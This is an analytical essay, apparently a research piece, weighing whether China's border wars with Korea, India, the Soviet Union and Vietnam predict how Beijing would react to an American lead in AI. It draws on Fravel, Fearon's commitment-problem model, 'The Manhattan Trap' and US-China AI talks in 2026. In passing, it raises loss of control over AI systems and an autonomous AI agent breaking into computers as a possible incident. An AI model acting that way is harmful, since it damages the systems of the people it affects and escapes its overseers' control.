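# Are China's Border Wars a Guide to How It Would React to a Rival's AI Breakthrough?

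## The border wars and the AI question they are used to answer

Would China use force to stop the United States from gaining a decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI)? No state has yet faced that choice, so any answer has to rest on other evidence, such as China's own record of going to war. Between 1950 and 1979, the People's Republic fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. Some scholars attribute much of that fighting to Chinese leaders' fear that their country's position was slipping and would soon be worse. If these scholars are right, and if an American lead in AI would produce the same fear, the wars suggest that China might use force to prevent that lead.

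Historians and political scientists have written a great deal about China's border wars, and a much newer literature deals with AI and the balance of power, but no published work seems to connect the two at length. Any full version of the comparison is therefore a reconstruction that draws on both literatures.

### Four conflicts

| Date | Opponent | Immediate trigger | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
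| October 1950 – July 1953 | The United States, South Korea and their allies, in Korea | United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel and advanced towards the Yalu, the river between Korea and China | An armistice, close to the line where the war began |
| October – November 1962 | India | India pushed military outposts forward into disputed land in the Himalayas | China declared a ceasefire after a month, pulled back in the east and kept the Aksai Chin plateau in the west |
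| March – August 1969 | The Soviet Union | Rival patrols on Zhenbao (Damansky), an island in the Ussuri river, where Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol | The two premiers met in September and border talks opened in October |
| February – March 1979 | Vietnam | Vietnam invaded Cambodia and overthrew a government allied with China | China withdrew after about four weeks; Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia until 1989 |

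The term "border war" fits these conflicts only loosely. It fits the war with India best, since the two armies fought over where the border ran, though Chinese leaders also suspected India of wanting to weaken their control of Tibet. The 1969 fighting consisted of a few small battles and was alarming mainly because both sides had nuclear weapons.

The Korean War hardly fits the label "border war", because China did not enter it over land that it claimed. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, an American-led army threw the invasion back, and by October that army was heading for the Chinese border. Beijing sent hundreds of thousands of troops across the Yalu to keep it away. But Korea is the only one of the four conflicts in which China fought the United States, so it probably deserves more weight in a comparison with AI than its poor fit with the label suggests.

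China's 1979 attack on Vietnam followed a run of border incidents, and Beijing presented it as a counterattack in self-defence. But China's leaders were at least as concerned with Cambodia and with the treaty Vietnam had signed with Moscow in November 1978. They wanted to punish Vietnam and show that a Soviet alliance would not protect it.

The four conflicts (together, the "border-war record") are only some of the cases in which China has used force. It also shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s and fought Vietnamese forces over islands in the South China Sea in 1974 and 1988. But China has handled most of its territorial disputes without force. Fravel (2007), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, counts 23 such disputes since 1949, with force used in only six. He attributes most of those six to a decline in China's bargaining power, meaning the land it held and the force it could project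 over the contested area.

### What a breakthrough in AI would be

Two terms for very capable AI recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses roughly this definition. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration, however, now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of any kind, so American officials who mention talks on superintelligence usually mean talks on AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the usage.

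Developers produce a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data on specialised chips in data centres. Both producing and running a model take computing power, which the field calls "compute". The finished model is a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, and an employee or a thief can copy the file. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download it. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, contrasts the increasingly capable open-weight models from Chinese companies with the closed ones that the most innovative American laboratories prefer. It also describes China as short of compute, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips.

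An AI breakthrough here means a jump in a rival's AI capability that leaders believe could shift the balance of power. Their belief matters more than the technology itself because leaders in Beijing would act on what they thought the Americans had, which they could overestimate or underestimate.

"Jump" may also be the wrong word, because models improve release by release, and unevenly. A system can outdo expert programmers and still fail at work that an office junior finds easy, so there would be no particular day when everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. CNAS divides the future into four phases (both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, both have it) but concedes that they could blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". The border-war comparison concerns the two middle phases, which would be the hardest to identify if AI improved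 gradually.

Even a clear technical lead would not by itself be decisive. CNAS lists five ways AGI could alter the balance between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over the systems, and political effects further downstream. Each depends on someone applying the technology to important tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and CNAS warns that turning capability into power could sometimes prove unworkable. It is unclear how much of this Chinese leaders would consider as they watched a rival pull ahead. If they feared the worst, they might act before knowing whether the rival could turn its lead into power.

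### Attacking early

Strategists distinguish two reasons for striking first. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, long before Iraq could have used it to make a bomb. A state attacks preemptively to forestall an enemy attack that it believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Egypt's airfields in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack.

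Preventive attacks stem from what political scientists call a commitment problem. A rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better, even though both would be better off with a bargain they could trust.

A Chinese attack to keep the United States from pulling ahead in AI would be preventive. It would come closer to preemption only if Beijing thought that Washington meant to strike as soon as its new systems were ready. A government that fears for its position five years from now is under less pressure to attack than one that expects bombers tomorrow, because it has time to catch up, negotiate, or steal what it lacks. American analysts also think about AI in preventive terms, and such thinking need not lead to open force. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal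 the technology if China gets AGI first. It also recommends an exercise, similar to a war game, in which American officials would work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI at all.

### The parts of the analogy

Someone who argues by historical analogy infers that two situations alike in some respects will be alike in another. Features of the known case are supposed to correspond to features of the new one. Nobody seems to have set out the correspondences between the border wars and AI in full, so the pairing below is a reconstruction of what a defender of the comparison would need.

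| | Known case: the border-war record | New case: an American lead in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is at stake | Disputed land, or a buffer along the frontier | China's standing in AI, and the wealth and military power that may come with it |
| What the rival does | Moves troops and outposts forward, or gains an ally on China's flank | Builds data centres, restricts chip sales, trains more capable models |
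| What leaders in Beijing expect | A worse position if they wait | A worse position if they wait |
| What they do | Attack, usually with limited aims | Attack in some form, from sabotage to open force |

The bottom right-hand cell is the prediction, and the rest of the table is there to support it. How well it does so depends on whether the similarities it lists are what caused the fighting. China may have attacked India in 1962 partly because its leaders were pessimistic and partly because Indian soldiers stood on ground that Chinese soldiers could reach and take. In that case the comparison is weaker, because an American lead in AI has no obvious equivalent to that ground. If pessimism was the main cause and the ground only determined where China attacked, the comparison looks much stronger. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about why China's leaders acted as they did,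 which a longer list of similarities would not provide.

### China, the United States and AI at the end of 2026

In late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were holding talks on AI while each tried to stop the other from getting something. The talks began in May, when President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and, as CNAS records, instructed their representatives to set up a channel. Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

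A broader announcement followed within days, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the Chinese version, published in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

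The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) discusses a speech that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on 10 November. Bessent expected the two countries to use that next round to compare how they test advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The incident channel has a similar purpose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely reason to use it would be an autonomous AI agent that broke into computers in either country. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. A working channel could keep Beijing from mistaking a runaway program for an American attack, but it would do much less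 to ease a fear based on an accurate picture of American progress.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details.

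It is less clear whether the promised November round took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published on 24 November, still listed it for that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as the 27th, but it remains unconfirmed that officials met that day.

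Meanwhile the contest over chips sharpened. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which closed off a way for Chinese companies to rent abroad what they could not buy. The latest restrictions have slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, and Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. On 4 December its foreign ministry warned the US against imposing a "technological iron curtain".

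The most useful judgement from these months may be that of Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council. VOA reports his view that the United States is ahead in AI but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has a good reason not to fight yet. McGuire is an American judging from outside what Chinese leaders believe, so this is weak evidence. The border-war comparison assumes that Beijing has concluded the gap is about to become too wide to close. If McGuire is right, that was not the situation in late 2026.

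### Three positions and four disputes

There are three possible positions on the comparison. The first is that the border wars are a guide, because China's leaders have fought when they saw their position slipping and would see a rival's AI breakthrough as more of the same decline. The second is a general distrust of historical analogies. People tend to choose the case that suits a conclusion they already hold, and three conflicts under Mao Zedong and one under Deng Xiaoping are a small number to generalise from. The third is to look for a different precedent, such as the early years of nuclear weapons, or to give up on precedent altogether because AI resembles nothing that came before it.

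Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions about how AI differs from a contested frontier:

- Could Beijing see the threat coming? An army on the march towards the Yalu is hard to miss, and a training run inside a company's data centre may not be.
- How fast would the balance shift, and would the shift last? A lead that China could close in a year gives it much less reason to fight than a permanent one.
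- What would there be to attack? Chinese troops could overrun an Indian outpost, but it is not obvious what they would have to hit to undo a lead in AI, or whether the damage would outlast the repairs.
- What do nuclear weapons change? Both countries have them, and a state with a second-strike capability (it can still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear first strike) may have less to fear from a rival's lead, unless the lead itself threatens that capability.

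## The case that the border wars are a guide

The best evidence that China fights when its position weakens comes from a study of its territorial disputes by Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fravel asks why Communist leaders started major crises over Taiwan only in 1954, 1958 and 1995. The island has mattered enormously to them since 1949. They have always been able to strike it, or at least the smaller islands its government holds, and no parliament or court could have stopped them. Because these conditions stayed the same for decades, they cannot explain why China used force in those years and not in others.

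### How a weakening claim leads to force

Fravel's explanation is based on bargaining power, which depends on how much of the disputed land a state holds and how much force it can project over the whole area. The local military balance is what counts, because even a country with a huge army needs most of it elsewhere.

A government with strong bargaining power can expect a good settlement from diplomacy, so it can wait. A government with little bargaining power is pessimistic, but in Fravel's theory the main danger comes when its position gets worse. A rival can weaken it by sending troops, fortifying positions or acquiring new weapons for the area, or by building roads or holding elections on the disputed land. Often the government matches the move and the balance holds. If it cannot, its leaders may decide that they are losing the dispute and that doing nothing will hurt them more in the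 long run than fighting now. They may then seize land, or strike mainly to show that they will defend their claim.

The motive is stronger when the land is valuable. It is also stronger when the state has other troubles at home or abroad, because its leaders then tend to assume that the rival is exploiting their weakness. Fravel (2023), in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War*, applies this idea to China today. He doubts that a faltering economy would lead Beijing to start a war as a distraction, but he thinks it would make China's leaders feel weak and react more sharply to outside challenges. If he is right, the same American lead in AI would look more threatening to Beijing when China's economy is doing badly.

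The 1962 war with India fits the theory closely. In November 1961 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, ordered his army to set up more posts on disputed ground. By the following summer it had built 36 in the western sector, covering about 3,000 square kilometres, and 34 in the east. Some stood behind Chinese positions. Chinese troops tried to block the advance without a major attack but failed. In late August a general staff officer, Lei Yingfu, reported that restraint would not stop the Indians. China was also recovering from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation. There was unrest in Xinjiang, and Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan was mobilising to invade the mainland. A Chinese diplomat recalled that Mao expected a war with India to bring ten years of stability on the border.

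India had its own reasons for pushing forward. By late 1961 its intelligence service had counted as many as 21 new Chinese posts in the west, controlling another 4,600 square kilometres. Both governments thought they were losing ground and regarded their own moves as defensive.

### Sixteen uses of force

Fravel tests the theory by comparing all 23 disputes and then following three of them (Taiwan, the Indian border and the Paracel Islands) over several decades to see whether force came after decline and whether stability brought peace. The quiet years matter to the test because someone looking for decline could find some before almost any war.

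To exclude minor scuffles, he counts only operations that China's top leaders clearly authorised and that involved at least a battalion or its naval equivalent, plus smaller actions that seized land. That leaves 16 uses of force in six disputes.

| Dispute | Uses of force | Does declining bargaining power explain them, in Fravel's view? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 1950–54, 1954, 1955, 1958, 1995–96 | Yes for the crises that began in 1954, 1958 and 1995; he treats the earlier clashes as a continuation of the civil war |
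| Indian border | 1959–61, 1962, 1967, 1986 | Yes, though the sources on 1967 are thin |
| Eastern Soviet border | 1969 | Yes |
| Vietnamese border | 1980, 1981, 1984 | No; China wanted to keep up pressure on Vietnam and resist Soviet influence |
| Paracel Islands | 1974 | Yes |
| Spratly Islands | 1988, 1994 | Yes for 1988; unclear for 1994 |

Fravel's data include only two of the four conflicts in the border-war record, those of 1962 and 1969. He leaves out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because China was not pursuing territory there, and the Korean War is also absent. Citing him in support of the whole record therefore goes beyond his findings.

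The evidence is good within its limits. On land, China fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, the neighbours strong enough to threaten its hold on disputed ground, and left the weaker ones alone. Elsewhere it fought mostly where it held little or nothing of what it claimed. In total it has seized less than 3 per cent of the territory it has contested. A government that used force simply because it could would more likely have attacked the weaker neighbours and seized more land.

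The most persuasive comparison is between the 1962 war and the 1986 standoff on the Indian border. In 1986 China occupied an Indian observation post, both armies rushed divisions to the area, and another war looked possible. But India had pushed forward only in one small area, China could match its deployments, and China had firm control of Tibet. Tensions eased the next year. The countries and the border were the same as in 1962, but China's position was slipping less and it was better able to respond.

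Fravel also considers rival explanations. China did not become more aggressive over Taiwan while the United States was fighting in Iraq after 2003, as it should have if it attacked whenever an enemy was distracted. Its many compromises in the early 1960s make little sense if it used force to build a general reputation for toughness. Domestic politics helps explain the timing of the 1958 crisis, since Mao wanted to rally the public behind the Great Leap Forward, but Fravel does not find the same motive in the other disputes.

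Taiwan is a more useful comparison with AI than the Himalayas, because the losses that alarmed Beijing over Taiwan were mostly strategic rather than territorial. In 1954 the United States was delivering fighter aircraft to the island and discussing a defence treaty with its government. In July Mao told the Politburo that China had to find ways to "destroy the possibility" of the treaty, and that further delay would be "a serious political mistake". In September Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island just off the mainland coast held by Taiwan's government. Washington and Taipei still signed the treaty in December. In 1957 China learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-tipped missiles on Taiwan, and the next year it shelled Jinmen again, partly to test how committed the Americans were.

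In the same history, American assurances made force less likely. When Chiang prepared to invade the mainland in 1962, an American ambassador assured his Chinese counterpart that Washington had no intention of supporting the invasion, and the crisis passed. American statements about Taiwan's status had a similar effect in 1999 and 2002. These cases support the view that Beijing reacts to shifts in American power as well as to troops at its border, although in each case China was still worried about territory it claimed.

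### Windows and warnings

Thomas Christensen makes a broader version of the argument in *Windows and War*, a chapter published in 2006. According to the essay *What Will Drive China to War?*, he argues that China uses force when its leaders expect to become more exposed to harm (a window of vulnerability opening) or to lose the ability to get something they want (a window of opportunity closing).

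Fravel says that Christensen influenced his thinking, but notes that he looks at China's bargaining power in a particular dispute, whereas Christensen looks at China's overall position in the international system. An American lead in AI would not change who holds a Himalayan pass, at least at first, but it could weaken China's overall position. Christensen's argument therefore applies more easily to AI, though Fravel's has a more precise measure of decline.

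The broader version also fits Korea and Vietnam, the two conflicts that Fravel leaves out. An American army on the Yalu would have left China more vulnerable for as long as it stayed, and Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, add that Beijing wanted to preserve a Communist ally in North Korea. By the end of 1978, China faced Soviet troops to the north and, because of Vietnam's treaty with Moscow, a Soviet ally on its southern border.

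Analysts still reason about China this way. Vijay Gokhale, a former Indian foreign secretary, argues in *How China Chooses War* (2026), a book excerpt in The Wire, that Beijing usually turns to force after other means have failed, or when its leaders think the strategic situation is "turning irreversibly against them". FPRI's *China's Closing Window* (2025) warns that narrowing options could push Beijing towards "reckless escalation". Both pieces restate the theory and add little independent evidence for it.

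Gokhale also thinks that China picks moments when its enemies are distracted, and he doubts that the 1962 war coincided with the Cuban missile crisis by chance. This is less convincing because China's general staff issued its advance order for the campaign on 8 October, two weeks before President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Allen Whiting, one of the first scholars to study China's use of force systematically, puts more weight on deterrence. His *China's Use of Force, 1950-96, and Taiwan* (2001) examines eight military engagements and finds that China balanced risk-taking with risk management. *China's Rap Sheet*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of the article, lists five common elements: China's leaders exaggerated the threat they faced, were willing to take on a stronger enemy, managed their risks carefully, gave warning in advance, and tried to seize the initiative.

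China's exaggerated fears and willingness to fight a stronger enemy in past conflicts suggest that it might well overrate an American AI breakthrough and act on that mistake. But China also managed risk carefully in those conflicts, which is evidence against an attack on the American homeland, because such an attack would be much harder to keep limited than a battle in the Himalayas. Whiting thought it was "virtually impossible" to predict China's behaviour towards Taiwan because so much depended on circumstance, and Taiwan is a far more familiar problem than superintelligence.

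China's habit of giving warning could help other governments judge whether it is about to use force. Godwin and Miller find that Beijing signalled its intentions before each of the four conflicts through official protests, authoritative press commentary and statements by leaders, and that its threats of force became more explicit as a crisis went on. The signals were meant to make fighting unnecessary, and sometimes they apparently worked. China warned the United States repeatedly as the American war effort in Vietnam grew between 1965 and 1968, and the two countries did not go to war. If Beijing still behaves this way, open force over AI would probably follow months of increasingly blunt public threats, and the absence of such threats would be mildly reassuring. Sabotage would probably come without warning, since a warning would help the Americans prevent it.

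### Why the logic does not need land

The argument so far rests on what China did in particular places, but the commitment problem would apply to any declining state and any valuable stake. The political scientist James Fearon set out its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

A rising state's inability to make binding promises can lead to war, as a stylised example shows. Two states share a stake worth 1 in each period. The declining state is strong enough to claim a share of p = 0.5 today, but only q = 0.2 from the next period on. It values each period at d = 0.9 of the one before, and would lose c = 1 by fighting a war. Holding the entire stake forever would be worth 1/(1 − d) = 10.

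Suppose first that it attacks now, and that the attack freezes the balance of power where it stands. It keeps half the stake for ever and pays for one war:

p/(1 − d) − c = 5 − 1 = 4

Now suppose that it accepts peace. The most that its rival can hand over today is the whole stake, worth 1. From the next period the rival is stronger and will give only enough to make fighting not worthwhile. By then a war would bring the declining state 0.2/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 1, so that is all it can expect. (If a war would bring less than nothing, it would simply accept nothing, which is why the formula contains a maximum.) The best peaceful offer is therefore:

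1 + d × max(0, q/(1 − d) − c) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Since 4 is more than 1.9, the declining state attacks. Both sides would do better if they could agree to split the stake equally for ever, because the declining state would get 5 instead of 4 and its rival would avoid the cost of war. The agreement fails because nobody can hold the rival to it later. If the stake, the cost of war and the hostility between the two states were the same but the balance were not going to change, q would stay at 0.5. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the same state would have no reason to fight.

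The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of anything about China or the United States. Later sections change them one at a time.

The same calculation could apply to trade, influence in Asia or safety from attack as well as to land. It requires that leaders see a large decline coming, that an attack would stop it, and that the losses from attacking would be acceptable. India's outposts in 1962 met these conditions reasonably well, at least as Mao saw them. The border wars alone cannot show whether an American AI project would meet them.

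### From the frontier to superintelligence

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the clearest account of why a state might attack a rival's AI project. It criticises the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does, by accepting the assumptions behind that idea for the sake of argument and asking what else would follow from them.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require military capability to advance so quickly that other states could not keep pace with their own projects. The new system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation is not at its rival's mercy. The other assumption is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

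If both assumptions hold, China would have good reason to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might then attack the data centres or chip factories the project depended on. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", although the usual term would be "preventive". They accept that full-scale nuclear war would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence. But they argue that Chinese leaders might expect a limited cyber or conventional attack to stay limited, and might prefer that gamble to permanent insecurity. Under a separate proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of such sabotage would deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence.

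Katzke and Futerman allow for three exceptions: a rival might not understand how important superintelligence is, might not know about the project, or might think it could win the race itself. The third seems closest to China's position in late 2026, if Chris McGuire is right that Beijing still believes it can catch up. It is also the least stable, since a government that expects to win has little reason to attack, but that changes if it stops expecting to win.

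They limit their argument to superintelligence. They note that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which need not give a decisive advantage to the country that built it first. An American model somewhat better than its Chinese competitors would fall well short of what they describe.

The link between this argument and the border wars is a reconstruction of how a defender might reason. The commitment problem explains why a state facing permanent military inferiority might attack, and the border-war record suggests that China's leaders have been willing to act on such reasoning. Mao, in his 1954 warning about delay, and Lei Yingfu, in his 1962 report, both weighed the dangers of waiting against those of using force. A defender could add that the stakes in AI would be far higher. In 1969 China ambushed a patrol from the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower,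 on a small river island, after the Soviets had doubled their infantry divisions in the region. If leaders took that risk for so little land, they might take a larger one to avoid permanent inferiority.

I would not put much weight on that last step. The ambush may have been acceptable partly because the island was small, which gave neither side much reason to turn a fight over it into a general war. A strike on data centres inside the United States would be harder to present as a local quarrel. Higher stakes strengthen a government's reasons to act, but also its opponent's reasons to retaliate.

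### Far more compromise than force

The most direct objection to this argument comes from Fravel's own figures. China offered concessions in 17 disputes and used force in six. Some disputes fall into both groups. For example, China ambushed the Soviet patrol in 1969 and signed an agreement on the same border in 1991. Fravel concludes that China has been less belligerent than several leading theories would have predicted. Based on these totals alone, the best guess is that Beijing would compromise in its next dispute.

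A defender can reply that the totals mix disputes in which China's position was secure with disputes in which it was weakening. China's concessions to Burma or Kazakhstan are weak evidence of how it behaves when it is losing. A more relevant figure would be how often China used force once its position had begun to decline. Fravel does not calculate this, but his cases show that China did not always do so. In 1959, for example, South Vietnam evicted Chinese fishermen from part of the Paracels, and China's navy was too weak to respond with force.

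The dispute with Japan over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands is a more recent example. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the islands from a private owner, which Beijing saw as a further blow to its already weak claim. Fravel's *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (2016) describes how China froze high-level contacts and began regular patrols close to the islands, but did not use armed force. Fravel thinks the main reason for this restraint was deterrence, above all the American alliance with Japan. The patrols also strengthened China's position, which gave Beijing a way to stop its claim from weakening further without a war.

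That pattern seems a better guide to an AI rivalry with the United States than the attack on India. Godwin and Miller note that none of China's crises with the United States after the Korean War led to direct fighting, which they attribute partly to Beijing's awareness of American power. *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Holliday, Logan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that China may accept sharper escalation where the United States is not directly involved, but in an AI race the United States would be the opponent. The record therefore better supports a prediction that Beijing would push back hard, perhaps through espionage, cyber operations or a crash programme of its own, than a prediction of open attack.

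The other half of the objection is harder to answer. Fravel chose his cases because they were disputes over land, so they cannot show how China reacts to other kinds of decline. The Korean War and the 1979 invasion of Vietnam help a little because neither was mainly about territory, but both involved hostile forces or a hostile alliance on China's borders. A distant rival's growing strength at home did not prompt China to attack in any of the four conflicts.

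China has faced that situation without going to war. When American precision weapons helped rout Iraq's army in 1991, Chinese commanders could see how far behind they were, and China responded by modernising its forces. A defender would say that the gap of 1991 did not threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas superintelligence might. That may be right, but the border wars offer no evidence about what superintelligence could do.

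## The case that historical analogies mislead

Even an accurate account of the border wars may be a poor guide to what China would do about AI. Historians and psychologists have found that people often pick a precedent because it is recent, vivid or similar on the surface, and then treat what they infer from it as evidence about the new situation. American officials made some of the best-documented mistakes of this kind. One precedent they used was China's entry into the Korean War, which they took as a guide to when China would fight again.

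### Lessons from the last war

The historian Ernest May published *"Lessons" of the Past* in 1973. History News Network's *History and Military Policy* quotes his view that makers of foreign policy "ordinarily use history badly". They usually pick the most recent comparable event and expect the next one to go the same way. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, was so determined to avoid Woodrow Wilson's mistakes after the First World War that he worried too much about a revival of Germany and Japan and too little about the Soviet Union.

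According to May, American policy in June 1950 was to keep American forces out of a war in Korea. When North Korea invaded the South, Harry Truman and his advisers thought of the 1930s, when the democracies had let aggressors take one territory after another. They reversed the policy, May writes, "because of a presumed historical maxim".

This does not show that Truman was wrong to fight, since bad reasoning can lead to a good decision. The accepted lesson of 1950 has also changed. May questioned the decision to fight at all. In 2021, Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that the mistake was leaving too few American troops in Korea to deter the invasion.

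Historians also disagree about why China fought in Korea. If Beijing fought mainly to keep a hostile army away from its border, the war fits the theory that China uses force when its position is slipping. But Chen Jian, in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), used newly available Chinese sources to argue that Mao also wanted to promote revolution in Asia and mobilise the country at home. Mao was preparing to intervene well before American troops crossed the 38th parallel. If Chen is right, the American advance explains less of Mao's decision, and Korea is weaker evidence about how China responds to an approaching threat.

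In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why some events become lessons and others do not. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) summarises three of his explanations: politicians draw on what they experienced themselves, on events that marked their generation, and on the last war their country fought. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) makes a similar point and adds that this leaves people reasoning from "a very small historical sample".

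Jervis also thought that people notice what happened and pay too little attention to why. In a review of his book, the Australian Army website The Cove describes the resulting fallacy, which is to assume that one event caused another because it came first. War followed concessions to Hitler, so many politicians concluded that concessions to any aggressor would lead to war. But Hitler may have been unusually hard to satisfy.

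The 1962 war can be misread in the same way. China attacked after India's advance, but also after troubles at home and the scare over Taiwan, and the order of events doesn't show how much each mattered. Fravel's comparison with the 1986 standoff helps, but it is only one comparison, and much else about China had changed by 1986.

Once people adopt a lesson, they tend to find support for it. In an earlier article, Jervis argued that decision-makers fit new information into theories they already hold. Someone who believes that China signals before it fights could read its warning about a "technological iron curtain" as an early signal. Someone who does not believe this could read the same words as an ordinary complaint about trade restrictions.

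### How Korea shaped the war in Vietnam

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the role of a few analogies in the Lyndon Johnson administration's decisions to bomb North Vietnam in February 1965 and to send large numbers of ground troops to the South that July. Khong studied records of the deliberations and interviewed former officials. He argues that policymakers use analogies for six tasks. Analogies help them define the situation, judge the stakes and find a course of action. They also help them assess whether an option would succeed, whether it is morally right and what its dangers are.

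Korea was the most important precedent in 1965. If Vietnam was another Korea, then a Communist North was attacking its neighbour with outside support, and the conflict was not a civil war among the South Vietnamese. By the same analogy, the stakes were high, because unpunished aggression would invite more. It also followed that the United States should send forces, as it had in 1950, that it could expect to succeed, since South Korea had survived, and that it would be right to resist an aggressor.

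The danger was that China would intervene, as it had in Korea in 1950 after American leaders discounted its warnings. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state in 1965, had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia in 1950, so he had the kind of first-hand experience Jervis had in mind.

Khong's best evidence is that the Korean analogy helps explain how the United States intervened in Vietnam as well as why. A general wish to contain communism could have justified much heavier bombing or an invasion of North Vietnam, but Johnson increased the bombing gradually and sent troops to the South without calling up the reserves. Fear of a second war with China, after Korea, would explain these limits. Johnson also wanted to protect his domestic programme from a large and expensive mobilisation, so the Korean analogy was probably not the only reason for restraint.

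Officials may choose a policy for other reasons and then find an analogy to win support for it. Mumford gives many examples of analogies used to persuade, including a letter in which Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, compared Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 to Hitler's early moves. Khong answers that Johnson's officials also invoked Korea in private. This makes it harder to dismiss the analogy as a justification added afterwards, though officials also try to persuade each other in private.

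In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, challenged the comparison in a long memorandum on how South Vietnam differed from South Korea. In Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, on behalf of a fairly stable government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. In Vietnam it had no such mandate, Saigon had seen repeated coups, and much of the fighting was an insurgency inside the South. Ball's colleagues went on using the Korean comparison, which Khong takes as a sign of how firmly people hold on to an analogy once they have adopted it.

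The Korean analogy seems to have misled officials most about the war inside South Vietnam. Their inferences about China have held up better. Beijing backed its warnings to Washington by sending more than 300,000 engineering, anti-aircraft and other troops to North Vietnam in rotation between 1965 and 1968. The United States never invaded the North, so nobody can be sure that China would have sent an army to fight an invasion.

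That prediction was much easier than one about AI. American officials were asking how Mao would respond to an American army moving towards China's border through a Communist neighbour, a situation he had faced fifteen years earlier. They could also check the precedent against current warnings and troop movements.

### The six tasks applied to AI

Khong's tasks are those of people choosing their own country's policy. Applying them to a prediction about Beijing requires imagining Chinese leaders reasoning from China's past wars as they consider an American lead in AI. Khong did not apply them this way himself.

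| Task | Korea as a guide to Vietnam in 1965 | The border wars as a guide to an American AI lead | Evidence specific to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Define the situation | An outside attack, not a civil war | The United States is encroaching and China is losing ground | Mixed: chip restrictions are real, but Beijing may still believe it can catch up |
| Judge the stakes | High, because unpunished aggression would spread | At least as high as in a border dispute | Little: the answer depends on what advanced AI can do |
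| Find a course of action | Send American forces | Attack early, with limited aims | None from the wars |
| Estimate success | Good, because South Korea survived | Fairly good, because a limited attack stopped India's advance | None from the wars |
| Judge whether it is right | Resisting aggression is right | Force is self-defence | Some: Beijing already describes American restrictions as unjust |
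| See the dangers | China might enter the war | The fighting can be kept limited | None from the wars |

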